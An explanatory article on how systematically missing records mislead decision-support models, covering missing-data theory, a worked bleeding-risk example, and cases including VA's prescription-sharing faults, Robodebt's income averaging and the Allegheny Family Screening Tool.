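# How decision-support models should behave when key records are systematically missing

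## What it means for records to be systematically missing

A decision-support model is a statistical, machine-learning or language model whose output informs a person's or an agency's decision about a case. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will deteriorate, lenders to estimate which borrowers will repay, and welfare and child-protection agencies to rank claims and referrals for caseworkers' attention. In medicine they range from sepsis alerts, which use frequent measurements, to the Pooled Cohort Equations, a fairly simple formula for cardiovascular risk. Lin, Groenwold and colleagues (2025) observe in *Addressing Missingness in Predictive Models That Use Electronic Health Record Data* that most such algorithms in health record systems are unregulated, that their users often cannot see how they work, and that guidelines for building them give little advice on missing data.

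Nearly all decision-support models depend on records that other people made for other purposes, often in other institutions, and some of those records never arrive. Often this does little harm, because the people with gaps in their records resemble everyone else and the model just has less information. Records are systematically missing when some kinds of people are more likely than others to have gaps. The people with gaps then differ from the rest, and a model that fills the gaps as if they were alike will be wrong about them, with nothing in its output to show the error.

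### How records get lost

In health care, the simplest way for records to be missing is that the patient went somewhere else for care. All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, takes most participants' health records from the organisation that enrolled them. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* (Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared those records with insurance claims for 246,128 participants between 2011 and 2021. Of the diagnosis, procedure and drug codes in the two sources, 59.4% fell in months when only one source showed any activity for that person. Claims are also incomplete, because they leave out uninsured care and care that patients pay for in cash. The figure therefore does not measure how much is missing from the health records, but it does mean that anyone working from one source alone would have missed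 a great deal.

The gaps also differed between groups. Claims held relatively more, and health records relatively less, for older participants, people with lower incomes or less schooling, Hispanic participants and people with schizophrenia. The pattern was strongly reversed for people who enrolled through the veterans' health system, perhaps because veterans seek less care outside it.

The institution knows that other records exist but does not receive them. *Supplementing claims data with outpatient laboratory test results to improve confounding adjustment* (2012) describes this problem for laboratory tests in the United States. An insurer's data may contain the bill for a blood test but not the result, because the insurer has no data-exchange agreement with the laboratory that ran it. Even databases that link to large national laboratory chains may hold results for well under half of outpatient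 tests, and the share depends heavily on where the patient lives and which companies serve the area.

Records can also be missing because software fails to match them to the right patient. The main hospitals of UCLA Health and Cedars-Sinai, two Los Angeles health systems, are five miles apart, and many patients use both. On the evening before an appointment, a module called Care Everywhere queries nearby hospitals for the patient's records. It compares 12 identifiers, such as name, birth date and phone number, adds up a score, and accepts a match only if exactly one candidate passes the threshold. Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, checked it against a second matching system that could also use Social Security numbers. Care Everywhere found 61.5% of the patients whom at least one of the systems could match. The true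 share is probably lower, since this count leaves out patients whom both systems missed. Typing errors, changed addresses and compound surnames (Smith at one hospital, Smith-Jones at the other) accounted for some of the failures.

Designers have a reason to make such systems strict, because a false match puts a stranger's history into the patient's file. At the second system's strictest setting, the reviewers found no false matches, but the system identified only 30.6% of shared patients.

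Institutions also remove records on purpose. Courts seal or expunge convictions, and agencies destroy old files when a retention period ends. Expungement differs from the other cases because the law intends the gap, so a model that tried to reconstruct the record would defeat the law's purpose.

### Flagged and silent gaps

It matters whether the data show that something is missing. A gap is flagged if the data mark the value as unknown, and silent if the gap looks like a real value, such as "no diagnosis". The laboratory example contains both. A bill without a result is a flagged gap, because it shows that someone ran the test but does not give the value. A test during a hospital stay may not be billed separately, and the gap is then silent, because the insurer's data look the same as if nobody had ordered the test.

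*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a large, unflagged gap in a regional healthcare provider's electronic records. The records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, while figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the share of adults in the region with at least one dose between 75.7% and 90.3%. The likely explanation is that people got their shots at pharmacies and football stadiums, and the provider never received the records.

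If the tested adults had the same vaccination rate as the region, then between 59% and 84% of the patients without a vaccination mark had received a dose, and "not vaccinated" was false for most of that group. The tested adults' rate may have been different, since people who come in for a test can differ from those who stay home.

Systematically missing records cause errors in one direction. A vaccination mark is reliable because staff rarely enter one without reason, but a blank may mean either that the patient wasn't vaccinated or that nobody told the hospital. Survey researchers call this underreporting. The amount of underreporting can change overnight, with no change in anyone's health, if the hospital adds a vaccination question to its intake form. Zhou and colleagues set out to solve this problem.

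Identity matching produces the same ambiguity. In the Los Angeles study, Care Everywhere returned no match for about 695,000 of the 849,157 patients. Most of them probably had no file at the other hospital, but Bell and colleagues' counts imply that roughly 13% did. Both groups got the same "no match found" result.

Gianfrancesco and Goldstein (2021) warn in *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* that treating the absence of a diagnosis code as the absence of the disease can bias a study. They also note that a patient whose records stop for a long stretch and then resume looks like someone who needed few visits, though another hospital may have been treating them during that time.

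### Why a record is missing

Whether a gap in the records misleads depends on what caused it. The standard vocabulary goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examines when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing. In this section, M is the missingness pattern, or mask, which lists the inputs that are present and absent for a case. O is the values the analyst can see, and U is the hidden values.

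Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if P(M | O, U) = P(M), meaning that the probability of a given pattern of missing data does not depend on any value, observed or unobserved. For example, if a network fault destroys every transfer that a hospital sent on one Tuesday night, the patients who lost records differ from the others only by chance. Rubin used the phrase "observed at random" rather than this label.

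Data are missing at random (MAR) if P(M | O, U) = P(M | O). The chance that a value is missing may depend on the observed data, but given those data it does not depend on the hidden values. The name can mislead, because the gaps can be very uneven. Laboratory results could be MAR, for example, if region and laboratory company alone decide whether a result reaches the insurer, and the insurer has both on file. Two patients in the same region with the same company would then be equally likely to lose a result, whatever the results were. Errors in matching records can also produce MAR data. Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, ran a matching algorithm on four pairings of Indiana databases and found that it caught from 70% to 97% of true matches, depending on the patients' age group and the database.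 Much of the spread seems to come from how the databases write dates of birth. Age and database are both on file, so if nothing else affects matching, the lost records are MAR.

Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends on unobserved values, even after the analyst accounts for all the observed data. For example, a psychiatric clinic might release files only with the patient's signed consent, and patients with the most serious diagnoses might refuse more often. Whether a file is missing would then depend partly on the diagnosis it contains.

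When data are missing at random (MAR), patients with a missing value have the same distribution of that value as patients whose value was recorded and whose other observed data match. An analyst can therefore use complete records to estimate what the incomplete ones probably contain. When data are missing not at random (MNAR), that inference fails, making patients with missing values look too much like the rest.

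Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, showed that the literature uses "missing at random" (MAR) for two different conditions. The weaker one concerns only the gaps that occurred in the data set at hand, and the stronger one concerns every gap that could have occurred. Two statisticians once disagreed in print over whether a data set with no gaps was MAR, because each had a different condition in mind. The weaker condition is sometimes enough for analysing a finished data set, but a decision-support model needs the stronger one because it will be used for new people with new gaps in their records.

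Whether a gap counts as MAR can also change between training and use. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, consider a model that estimates the risk of severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes anticoagulants (blood thinners). A patient with a severe head injury may be unable to answer the question, so a missing answer is evidence of severe injury. In the training data the diagnosis is known, and a gap that depends only on the diagnosis counts as MAR. For a new patient, the gap depends on a diagnosis that is not yet known and that the model is meant to predict.

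### A worked example

Suppose a model estimates the risk of a serious bleed for patients whose doctors are considering a blood thinner. All 10,000 patients have also been to a second hospital, where 2,000 of them had a serious bleed. Those 2,000 have a 30% risk of a future serious bleed, and the other 8,000 have a 5% risk. The second hospital should send a record showing whether each patient had a serious bleed there, but the record is missing for 1,000 of the 2,000 who did and 1,000 of the 8,000 who didn't.

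| Bleed at the other hospital | Outside record | Patients | True risk | Expected bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Arrived | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| No | Arrived | 7,000 | 5% | 350 |
| Yes | Missing | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| No | Missing | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| All with a missing record | | 2,000 | 17.5% | 350 |
| All patients | | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

Records are missing for half of the patients with a history and one in eight of those without. Whether a record is missing depends on what it would have shown, so these records are missing not at random (MNAR). This may be because people who are bleeding arrive by ambulance and a clerk types their names in a hurry.

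Now suppose the developers trained the model on complete files, where it learned the correct figures of 30% and 5%, and the hospital's software stores a missing record as "no history". The model then gives all 2,000 patients without a record a risk of 5%, when their true risk is 17.5%. It predicts 100 bleeds among them, but 350 occur. The error comes from how the software stores missing records, and the model's estimates are still correct for patients whose records arrived.

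The model is miscalibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities don't match observed frequencies. If a model gives a large group of patients a 5% risk of bleeding, about 5 in 100 of them should bleed. Here 9,000 patients get a 5% prediction, and 700 of them (7.8%) bleed. The prediction is correct for 7,000 of these patients, so the error falls entirely on the other 2,000. A reviewer who looked only at the total might consider the error modest, so calibration should be checked separately for each missingness pattern.

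If the gap is silent, the 9,000 patients look identical, and the best any model can do from this one input is to give them all 7.8%, which is too high for most and far too low for the rest. If the gap is flagged, a model can give 5% to the 7,000 and 17.5% to the 2,000. It can also abstain, which means that it withholds its prediction, reports that it has done so and leaves the case to another process, such as a nurse who phones the other hospital. With a silent gap, the model cannot identify the patients on whom it should abstain.

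### Why the data cannot settle the question

Knowing that its records are missing not at random (MNAR) would help the hospital, but it cannot learn this from its own data, however many patients it has.

Suppose a year has passed and the hospital knows who bled. Among patients whose record arrived, 650 bled, and 300 of those (46%) had a history. Another 7,350 did not bleed, and 700 of those (9.5%) had a history. Among the 2,000 without a record, 350 bled and 1,650 did not. An analyst who assumes MAR applies the same percentages to these patients and concludes that about 162 of the 350 had a history, and about 157 of the 1,650. The analyst therefore estimates that 319 of the 2,000 had a history, when 1,000 did.

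This mistaken account perfectly fits all the data the hospital can see. Under this account, records went missing more often for patients who later bled (35%) than for those who did not (18%), and history had no further effect on whether a record was missing. The hospital could not refute the account without seeing the missing histories.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved, in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, that for any MNAR model fitted to a data set, there is a MAR model that fits exactly as well but makes different predictions about the hidden values. An MNAR model can be split into a part that describes what the analyst can see, including how often each missingness pattern occurs, and a part that describes the hidden values given the visible ones. Only the first part can be checked against the data, so replacing the second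 with the version that MAR implies leaves the fit unchanged. A statistical test can appear to favour one model over the other only by assuming a particular form for the MNAR model, and that assumption can't be checked against the data either.

An analyst can still learn something by modelling which visible characteristics predict a gap, as Carpenter and Smuk (2021) suggest in *Missing data*. If any do, and they are relevant to the question, MCAR is doubtful. This modelling cannot distinguish MAR from MNAR, so Carpenter and Smuk recommend sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the work under several plausible assumptions about the missing values and seeing how far the answer moves. In the worked example, the assumptions would have to range from 319 histories to 1,000, and the only way to narrow that range is to obtain some of the missing records.

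The 17.5% bleed rate is easier to find than the patients' histories. Anyone who flagged the 2,000 patients and tracked their outcomes can count 350 bleeds, whichever explanation of the gaps is true. But the count is complete only if the hospital learns of every bleed, and a patient who went to the other hospital for one bleed may well go back there for the next.

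## How lost records have misled clinical models and alerts

The hospital in the worked example stored a missing record as "no history", and its model then underestimated the risk. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for military veterans, had a similar problem with prescriptions from October 2020. The software involved was a drug alert, which follows fixed rules and is much simpler than a decision-support model but depends on records from other sites in the same way.

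### Drug alerts at Veterans Affairs

VA is moving from its old record system to one from Oracle Health (formerly Cerner). The medical centre in Spokane, Washington, switched over on 24 October 2020 and four more sites followed in 2022, while 166 medical centres stayed on the old system. Veterans can use any VA facility, so the two systems share prescriptions through a database called the Health Data Repository.

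Case (2024), in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, explained to a House subcommittee how VA checks prescriptions across its old and new systems. Every drug that VA uses has its own identifying number. When a doctor at a new-system site prescribes a drug, the software sends that number to the repository. If the patient later goes to an old-system site and a doctor there orders another drug, the old system uses the numbers in the repository to check the new order for interactions, duplicates and allergies.

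The repository had the wrong numbers for many prescriptions. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report from VA's Office of Inspector General, traced this to an error in Oracle Health's code. The error affected prescriptions that went through VA's mail-order pharmacies, which fill about 80% of outpatient prescriptions. When a pharmacy processed one prescription together with another, the repository could end up with the same number for different drugs. Patients got the right pills, and the new system's own records were correct, but the old system's alerts relied on the incorrect copy in the repository.

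A wrong number can trigger a false alert about a drug the patient doesn't take, or prevent a real alert because the drug the patient does take is no longer on the list. Doctors can notice a false alert but not a missing one, which may be why the error lasted so long. On 31 March 2023 a doctor at an old-system site got an interaction warning about two drugs that, as staff there noted, do not interact. VA's technical staff found the cause the same day. The new sites had been sending wrong numbers since October 2020. Before launch, testers had checked that data travelled from the new system to the repository, but nobody had checked what doctors at old-system sites would receive from it.

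Oracle Health fixed the code on 7 April 2023, but the fix covered only prescriptions from that date on. In December 2023 the repository still held wrong data for about 120,000 patients, and about 67,000 of them had received prescriptions at old-system sites. By then, VA's pharmacy council had withdrawn its request for corrected data. Prescriptions expire after a year, so the council accepted that the last wrong entries would lapse by April 2024.

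The investigation also found other transmission faults, which left drug and allergy entries missing, duplicated or incorrect. Doctors at old-system sites could see discontinued drugs listed as active, and allergy warnings could fail to appear or appear for the wrong drug. VA could not determine which patients these faults had affected, so it classed as "at risk" everyone who had received a prescription or had an allergy on file at a new-system site. By September 2023, this group included about 250,000 people. How many of them were harmed was unknown.

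VA OIG describes a veteran whose brain injury had left the adrenal glands underactive, a condition that can become life-threatening without a daily steroid, prednisone. In spring 2023 the patient was due to enter a residential programme at a site using the old system. Four days beforehand, a pharmacist there reviewed the patient's medications, but the data lacked the latest prednisone prescription, which was about a month old. On admission, a nurse practitioner went through the list again with the patient, who could not say what some of the drugs were for. Prednisone seemed to have ended at least three months earlier, so the nurse practitioner didn't order it.

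On the fifth day the patient became withdrawn, then angry, and felt faint. They told a nurse they needed prednisone for life, and the nurse replied that it was not on the list. The patient then found the active prescription on a phone and went by ambulance to an emergency room, which supplied the drug.

The missing prescription was only one of the causes. A separate read-only viewer showed records from both systems and would have displayed the prescription, and the patient's spouse, who helped with medication, took no part in the pharmacist's review. The old system did produce an alert at admission, but it was a false alert about an interaction between two drugs, and the nurse practitioner overrode it.

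From 31 March 2023, VA told prescribers at old-system sites to replace the automatic checks with several manual steps for any patient who had previously received care at a new-system site. This was slow because many veterans take ten or twenty medicines. Telling doctors not to trust an alert is a reasonable response to bad data, but it protects patients only if someone does the manual check. VA had no process for confirming that staff had received the instructions or were following them.

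The VA inspector general made nine recommendations and has since closed all of them as implemented. The first to close, on 7 November 2024, was the one on notifying patients. The one on correcting the repository closed in February 2025, the one on reviewing patients for harm in May 2025, and the last on 26 August 2025. VA plans to double its rollout of the new system in 2027, according to *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026). Until every site has switched, the two systems will have to keep exchanging prescriptions.

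VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) found that the new system also failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for clinical services between October 2020 and June 2021. If a doctor picked a destination from the menu that the system couldn't match to the order, the order went into a queue that staff did not know existed. The doctor got no warning, and the order looked as if it had gone through. VA clinicians made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 cases of harm, of which two were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a homeless patient at risk of suicide never got a follow-up appointment and later called a crisis line with a razor in hand. VA's deputy secretary objected that most unfilled orders came from human error such as mistakes in data entry, and that about 77% of the orders in the count were radiology studies that had not gone unfilled.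 The inspector general answered that the old system would have refused invalid orders and the new one accepted them. VA's own clinicians identified the 149 cases of harm, so that finding doesn't depend on who is right.

### Alerts that need evidence from two hospitals

An alert can fail without any software fault if each hospital holds only part of the evidence. For example, doctors normally diagnose chronic kidney disease only when signs of kidney damage have lasted at least three months. If a patient has one abnormal test at each of two hospitals, neither hospital may have enough evidence to detect the disease.

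*Electronic Health Record–Oriented Knowledge Graph System for Collaborative Clinical Decision Support* (Shang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets hospitals combine their findings about a patient without exchanging the original records. The system was run on 1,185 patients from non-kidney departments who had each visited at least two of three hospitals. Of these, 124 met the criteria for chronic kidney disease only when the hospitals' data were combined. Clinicians assessed 91 of the 124 and judged that 78 had the disease. An alert that used one hospital's records would have missed these patients, and nothing in those records would have revealed the failure. Because the study covered only patients who used more than one hospital, the share of patients missed this way would be lower among all patients.

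### Models that look accurate because outcomes are missing

Developers test a prediction model by comparing its scores with what happened to the patients afterwards. They often take both the inputs and the outcomes from one hospital network's records. If a patient gets some care elsewhere, both may be incomplete.

Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, measured how gaps in patients' records affect prediction models. They used records from two Massachusetts hospital networks, training on 180,950 patients from one and validating on 103,061 from the other. The patients were 65 or older, had Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, and either had a cardiovascular condition such as high blood pressure or diabetes or took medication for one. The researchers linked the records to Medicare claims, which should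 show care at any hospital. They then trained separate models to predict a heart attack or stroke, a major bleed, and death over the next year.

They split the patients by data continuity, which is the share of a person's encounters that one record system captures. A published algorithm estimated this share from signs of regular primary care in the local records. The top 20% of patients formed the high-continuity group, and the other 80% formed the low-continuity group.

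The measure of accuracy was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for the validation patients.

| Outcome | Data continuity | Share of events in local records | Event rate, local records | Event rate, linked data | AUROC, local outcomes | AUROC, linked outcomes |
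|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or stroke | Low | 28.1% | 7.5% | 26.8% | 0.750 | 0.659 |
| Heart attack or stroke | High | 59.9% | 12.0% | 20.0% | 0.835 | 0.802 |
| Major bleed | Low | 24.1% | 4.5% | 18.7% | 0.662 | 0.567 |
| Major bleed | High | 55.4% | 8.0% | 14.4% | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| Death | Low | 80.5% | 7.3% | 9.1% | 0.744 | 0.743 |
| Death | High | 88.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.848 | 0.849 |

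Across the training and validation sets, the hospitals' own records contained 21.0% to 28.1% of the non-fatal events in low-continuity patients and 55.4% to 66.1% in high-continuity patients. In the low-continuity group, the cardiovascular model scored 0.659 against outcomes linked with claims data but 0.750 against outcomes in the hospitals' own records, which is the score a developer without the claims would have reported.

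The model's performance score on local records is too high because the same missing records cause its errors and hide them. For example, a patient's heart disease may be recorded only by a cardiologist at another hospital, so the model predicts a low risk. If the patient then has a heart attack and goes to that hospital, the local file doesn't show it, and the test counts the prediction as correct. Patients with long local histories also tend to get higher risk scores and are more likely to return to the same network when something goes wrong, so the test partly measures how well the model predicts who will return.

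In the worked example, the model predicted a 5% risk of a serious bleed for the 2,000 patients with a missing record, and 350 of them (17.5%) bled. If the hospital learned of only 24% of those bleeds, the share that local records caught in the low-continuity validation group, it would count about 84 (4.2%). The model's prediction would then look slightly too high, even though the true rate was more than three times as high.

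Local records can also reverse which group appears to be at higher risk. Based on these records, low-continuity patients in the validation set had fewer heart attacks and strokes than high-continuity patients (7.5% against 12.0%), but in the linked data they had more (26.8% against 20.0%). The same reversal appears for major bleeds. A model trained on local outcomes could therefore wrongly learn that patients with less complete records are at lower risk.

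Deaths provide a check on this explanation. The networks also received information about deaths from outside sources such as Social Security, and local records included about 80% of deaths even in the low group. In that group, the AUROC for death was nearly the same against local outcomes (0.744) as against linked ones (0.743), as expected if missing outcomes cause the discrepancy.

Missing outcomes can't explain the whole difference between the two groups. Even for death, the model for high-continuity patients scored 0.849 and the model for low-continuity patients scored 0.743. Kar and colleagues think this is mainly because the inputs are wrong more often in the low-continuity group, where a condition diagnosed at another hospital appears to be absent. That is plausible, but low-continuity patients also died twice as often, and the study tested each model on its own group, so some of the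 gap may come from differences between the patients.

The linked event rates also look rather high. About 7% of the validation patients had a recorded ischaemic stroke in the year before they entered the study, and about 5% had a recorded heart attack, so a rate of 26.8% in the following year suggests a broad definition that counts some events that were not new. The exact capture rates are therefore less certain than the general pattern. The study also covers only older patients at two urban networks.

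### What the timing of a test reveals

The lost records discussed so far are diagnoses, prescriptions and outcomes. Laboratory tests add a further complication, because a doctor's decision to order a test is itself informative.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two large Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. For each kind of test, they compared how well the result and the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind) predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later.

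For 233 of the 272 tests, merely having the test on file was associated with survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. The risk of death was higher for 211 of these tests and lower for the other 22, which included tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol. Among patients with two consecutive tests of the same kind, either the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race for 174 kinds of test. For 118 of those, the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

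Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient, so the time of a white blood cell test can reflect how sick the patient is. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. The interval between tests shows a similar pattern. Patients with a normal count less than a day after a previous test had a survival rate of 78.9%, while those with an abnormal count after a gap of at least a year had rates above 95%.

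Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models, so their findings don't show that a hospital could replace test results with timestamps. Their data come from two hospitals in 2005 and 2006, and ordering habits differ between hospitals and change over time. Some tests also have a natural daily rhythm, so the hour of a test may partly reflect biology.

The study suggests how lost records could mislead a model, although it did not examine them. At a hospital with records of all of a patient's care, a missing test usually means that no doctor thought it necessary, which for most tests is a good sign. A model can learn this and use missingness as a predictor. If another hospital ran the test but the result never arrived, the file would look the same, and the model would treat the patient as though no doctor had been worried enough to order it. With routine tests, the model would make the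 opposite error and treat a patient who has regular cholesterol checks elsewhere as someone who never goes for a check-up.

### Whose records are most fragmented

The harm from lost records depends on which patients' records are lost. In the All of Us linkage study, Yang and colleagues found relatively more data in claims than in health records for participants who were older, poorer or Hispanic, those on Medicaid (the public insurance for people with low incomes), and those with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Race made little difference after adjustment for the other characteristics. People in rural areas had relatively more data in health records, possibly because they have fewer hospitals to choose from. Uninsured people did too, since they generate few claims.

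Of the participants whom the researchers matched to claims, 178,331 (41.5%) had no health records in the programme. Some had not authorised the programme to collect their records, some had joined online, and for others the records had yet to arrive. Their claims contained an average of 90 diagnosis codes each, so the lack of records was a poor guide to their health.

Most chronic conditions were associated with relatively more data in the health records. Yang and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis in those records may simply be a sign that they cover the patient well, rather than evidence that sick people's records are more complete.

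In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) counted the days with laboratory results and the days with medication orders for 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with severe disease (class 4 on a standard scale of physical health) had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1), and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore end up with a sicker group than the hospital treats.

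This seems to conflict with the Massachusetts results, where the patients with the most complete records died half as often as the rest, but the two studies measured different things. Rusanov and colleagues counted how much data a hospital had, while the Massachusetts researchers estimated what share of a patient's care the records covered. Someone with severe disease can have extensive records at one hospital and still get most of their care at others. Kar and colleagues recommend developing models on high-continuity patients, and cite earlier work in which such patients had about the same mix of illnesses as everyone else. But in their own validation data, the death rate was 4.5% for high-continuity patients and 9.1% for the rest. A developer who follows their advice should therefore check the model on low-continuity patients, with linked outcomes, before using it on them.

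## How missing records have misled public agencies and lenders

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services set up a debt-collection scheme that depended on records it knew it did not have, and it used estimates in their place.

### Robodebt

The scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, aimed to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their wages. It used an arithmetic rule and no machine learning, but many decision-support models share its central step of replacing unknown values with an average, which statisticians call mean imputation.

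Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The department had recipients' own fortnightly declarations, and the tax office had the yearly totals that employers reported. Neither had payslips showing when people earned the money.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department's software divided a person's annual wages evenly among the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they failed to. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, extracts from the official inquiry's report, shows that instead of the full year, the software often used whatever employment period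 the employer had given, which might not match the period worked.

A person might earn A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then lose the job and spend the year's other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly declaring no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 in total |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 in total |
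| Error per fortnight | −A$1,000 | +A$1,000 | 0 |

The averaged figures add up to the correct annual total, but the figure for each fortnight is wrong, and only the fortnights on benefits affect the debt. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The averaging rule then finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,850 in all, for a person who owes nothing. The department could add a 10% penalty. Averaging tends to overstate debts because people claim benefits when their income drops, so an average that includes their better months is higher than what they earned while claiming.

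Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had almost exactly this history. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student payment.

Averaging did much of its harm because most recipients did not have steady wages. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, analysed government data from 2010–11 to 2018–19 for the royal commission. In an article on Austaxpolicy, he reports that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year. The figure was about 5% for the unemployment payment, Newstart, and 5–10% for parenting payments. Among those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight. Many people also received benefits for only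 part of the year. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and another 500,000 or so joined during the year.

Before Robodebt, the department had a better way to fill the gap. Compliance officers looked through the file, talked to the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers. The new scheme gave that work to recipients, who might have to prove what they had earned five years earlier. According to a whistleblower, staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that the recipient or employer had already sent. The department's own pilot showed signs of the problem, and the royal commission calculated that at full scale 60% of the planned interventions would have produced debts that were probably inaccurate.

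The Department of Social Services had advised that averaging was unlawful, but the proposal that cabinet approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled that department while the proposal was being prepared. Another official misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The government stopped raising debts based on averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the practice did not comply with the law. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever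 class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion.

Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies that automate decisions open their rules and algorithms to independent experts and give people a clear way to seek review. These measures might well have stopped Robodebt, since anyone who knew how casual workers get paid could see the fault in the rule, but they help less when the rule is reasonable and the fault is in the data.

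### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a statistical model since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool combines the county's records on the children and adults named in a report, such as child welfare, jail and juvenile probation files. It estimates the chance that a child will be placed in foster care within two years and converts that estimate to a score from 1 to 20. Supervisors make the decision and can override the tool. State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations, whatever the score.

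The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited the tool with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, mainly using the version in service in 2021. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* notes that the records come from public agencies, so the database probably has nothing on a parent who sees a private therapist. Among people whose inputs were otherwise identical, the auditors found scores up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record. If private patients have similar troubles, the tool underrates the risk in families who can pay for private care, or overrates it in those who can't.

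Allegheny County has replied to this kind of criticism that using services does not always raise a score. Its Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) gives the example of public benefits, which lowered the score for 45% of families. But that example applies to the first version of the tool. The second version, which replaced it in November 2018, dropped benefits records and most behavioural health fields because the data had changed since the developers built the model. In January and February 2023, the ACLU asked the county for comment on the audit, but it had received none when it published.

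Records can also go missing inside the county's system. One person may have two identity numbers, and if the software that looks for duplicates misses one, the score can leave out the records under that number. State rules require the county to expunge old reports after one year and 120 days if investigators found them baseless, and after at least five years otherwise. The county also discovered that some of the model's inputs initially came from tables that did not yet hold the information when a call screener ran it. The developers had trained the model on finished case files, but screeners run it while staff are still entering the case.

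The county has a rule for the most obvious gaps. If it holds only demographic data, such as age, gender and address, for everyone named in a report, the tool is designed to give no score, and staff decide as they did before. In April 2017 this applied to about 10% of reports.

The tool withholds a score only when everyone named in a report has a blank history. If a report names four people and only one has a local record, such as a night in the county jail, the tool will score it. Because the tool codes presence in a database as 1 and absence as 0, the other three will look like people who have never had any trouble, even if one of them moved to Pittsburgh last year with a long child welfare history in Ohio.

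Withholding a score also has consequences, because screeners still have to decide whether to investigate. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they investigated 23% of unscored reports, compared with 31% of those with low scores and 41% overall. Perhaps they took the lack of a score as reassurance, or perhaps the allegations were milder. Among the investigated reports, 29% of those without a score led to services for the family, compared with 35% of those with low scores and 39% overall. If screeners had been passing over many dangerous cases, the unscored reports they did investigate would probably have led to services more often. This is weak evidence, though, because the agency also decides which families get services.

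It is unclear whether the rule still applies. The county's 2019 answers, published after the second version went live, describe it in the present tense. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version and classes 24% of all reports as high-risk, 4% as low-risk and 72% as other, with no category for unscored reports. The county's current web page, also titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, does not mention the rule. The second version also added birth records, which exist even for families who have never used a public service. If a birth record counts as more than demographic data, the tool may now score families for whom it has almost no other data.

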